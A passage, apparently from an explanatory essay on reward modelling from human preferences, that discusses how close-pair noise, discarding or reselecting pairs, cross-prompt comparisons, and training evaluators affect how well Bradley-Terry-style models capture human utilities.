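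Without a fixed curve, choices can't determine the overall scale of the gaps, just as they can't when the temperature is unknown. Kallus proves that the method finds the right language model as data accumulate, but the proof gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't show how many comparisons a developer needs. The method also assumes one curve for all pairs, so it can't describe the rectangle judgments, where accuracy depended on shape as well as area.

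### Leaving out close pairs

Discarding close pairs removes many wrong labels, but it also gives those pairs no weight when training selects the closest-fitting model. In the essay example, the model would then predict that evaluators prefer B to A 86% of the time, when they actually prefer A. If choices follow Bradley-Terry and the remaining pairs connect all the items, leaving some pairs out only loses information. The risk comes from using the formula to infer comparisons that people would make differently.

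How the developer identifies close pairs also matters. A rating of "slightly better" comes from the same impression as the choice, so dropping answers with that rating keeps close pairs only where the noise happened to be large. Suppose choices follow Bradley-Terry, and the developer keeps only answers where the perceived difference was above 3 units in either direction. A true difference of 0.1 then looks like 0.19, and a difference of 3 looks like 5.3. The order of the items stays the same, but the gaps between them grow by different proportions. Selecting pairs by a separate measurement, such as other evaluators' ratings, avoids this.

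Another option is to replace close pairs with pairs that differ more in utility. Sun and colleagues had their simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts, which usually differ more than two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt came from the middle of a ranking of ten. Training only on those close pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. When the two responses were the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts made little difference.

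The simulated annotators had scores for every response on a single scale. People may not have such a scale, and asking them whether a poem is better than a proof could add a new source of noise. The method needs to be tested with human evaluators before developers can rely on it.

### Training evaluators to fit the model

Developers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways to do this in sequential decision tasks. The first shows evaluators the information they would need to apply a chosen preference model. This is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the developer is trying to learn. The second trains people to follow the model, and the third changes the wording of the question. The new wording moved answers toward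 the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of model and setting.

The competing preference models in this research make nearly the same predictions for single-step decisions, and most developers treat a chatbot's answer as a single step. The remedy is therefore more relevant to robots and other agents that act over time. It also does little for pairs of nearly equal utility, because training can teach people what to look for but not to err at exactly the rate the logistic curve predicts.

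Training evaluators can also replace the preferences a developer wants to measure. Instructions that help an evaluator notice a consequence she cares about make her answers better evidence of her utilities. But if the instructions teach her a scoring rule she would reject on reflection, the reward model will fit her answers more closely and represent her values less well. A developer could check for this by showing trained evaluators the resulting behavior and asking whether they prefer it.
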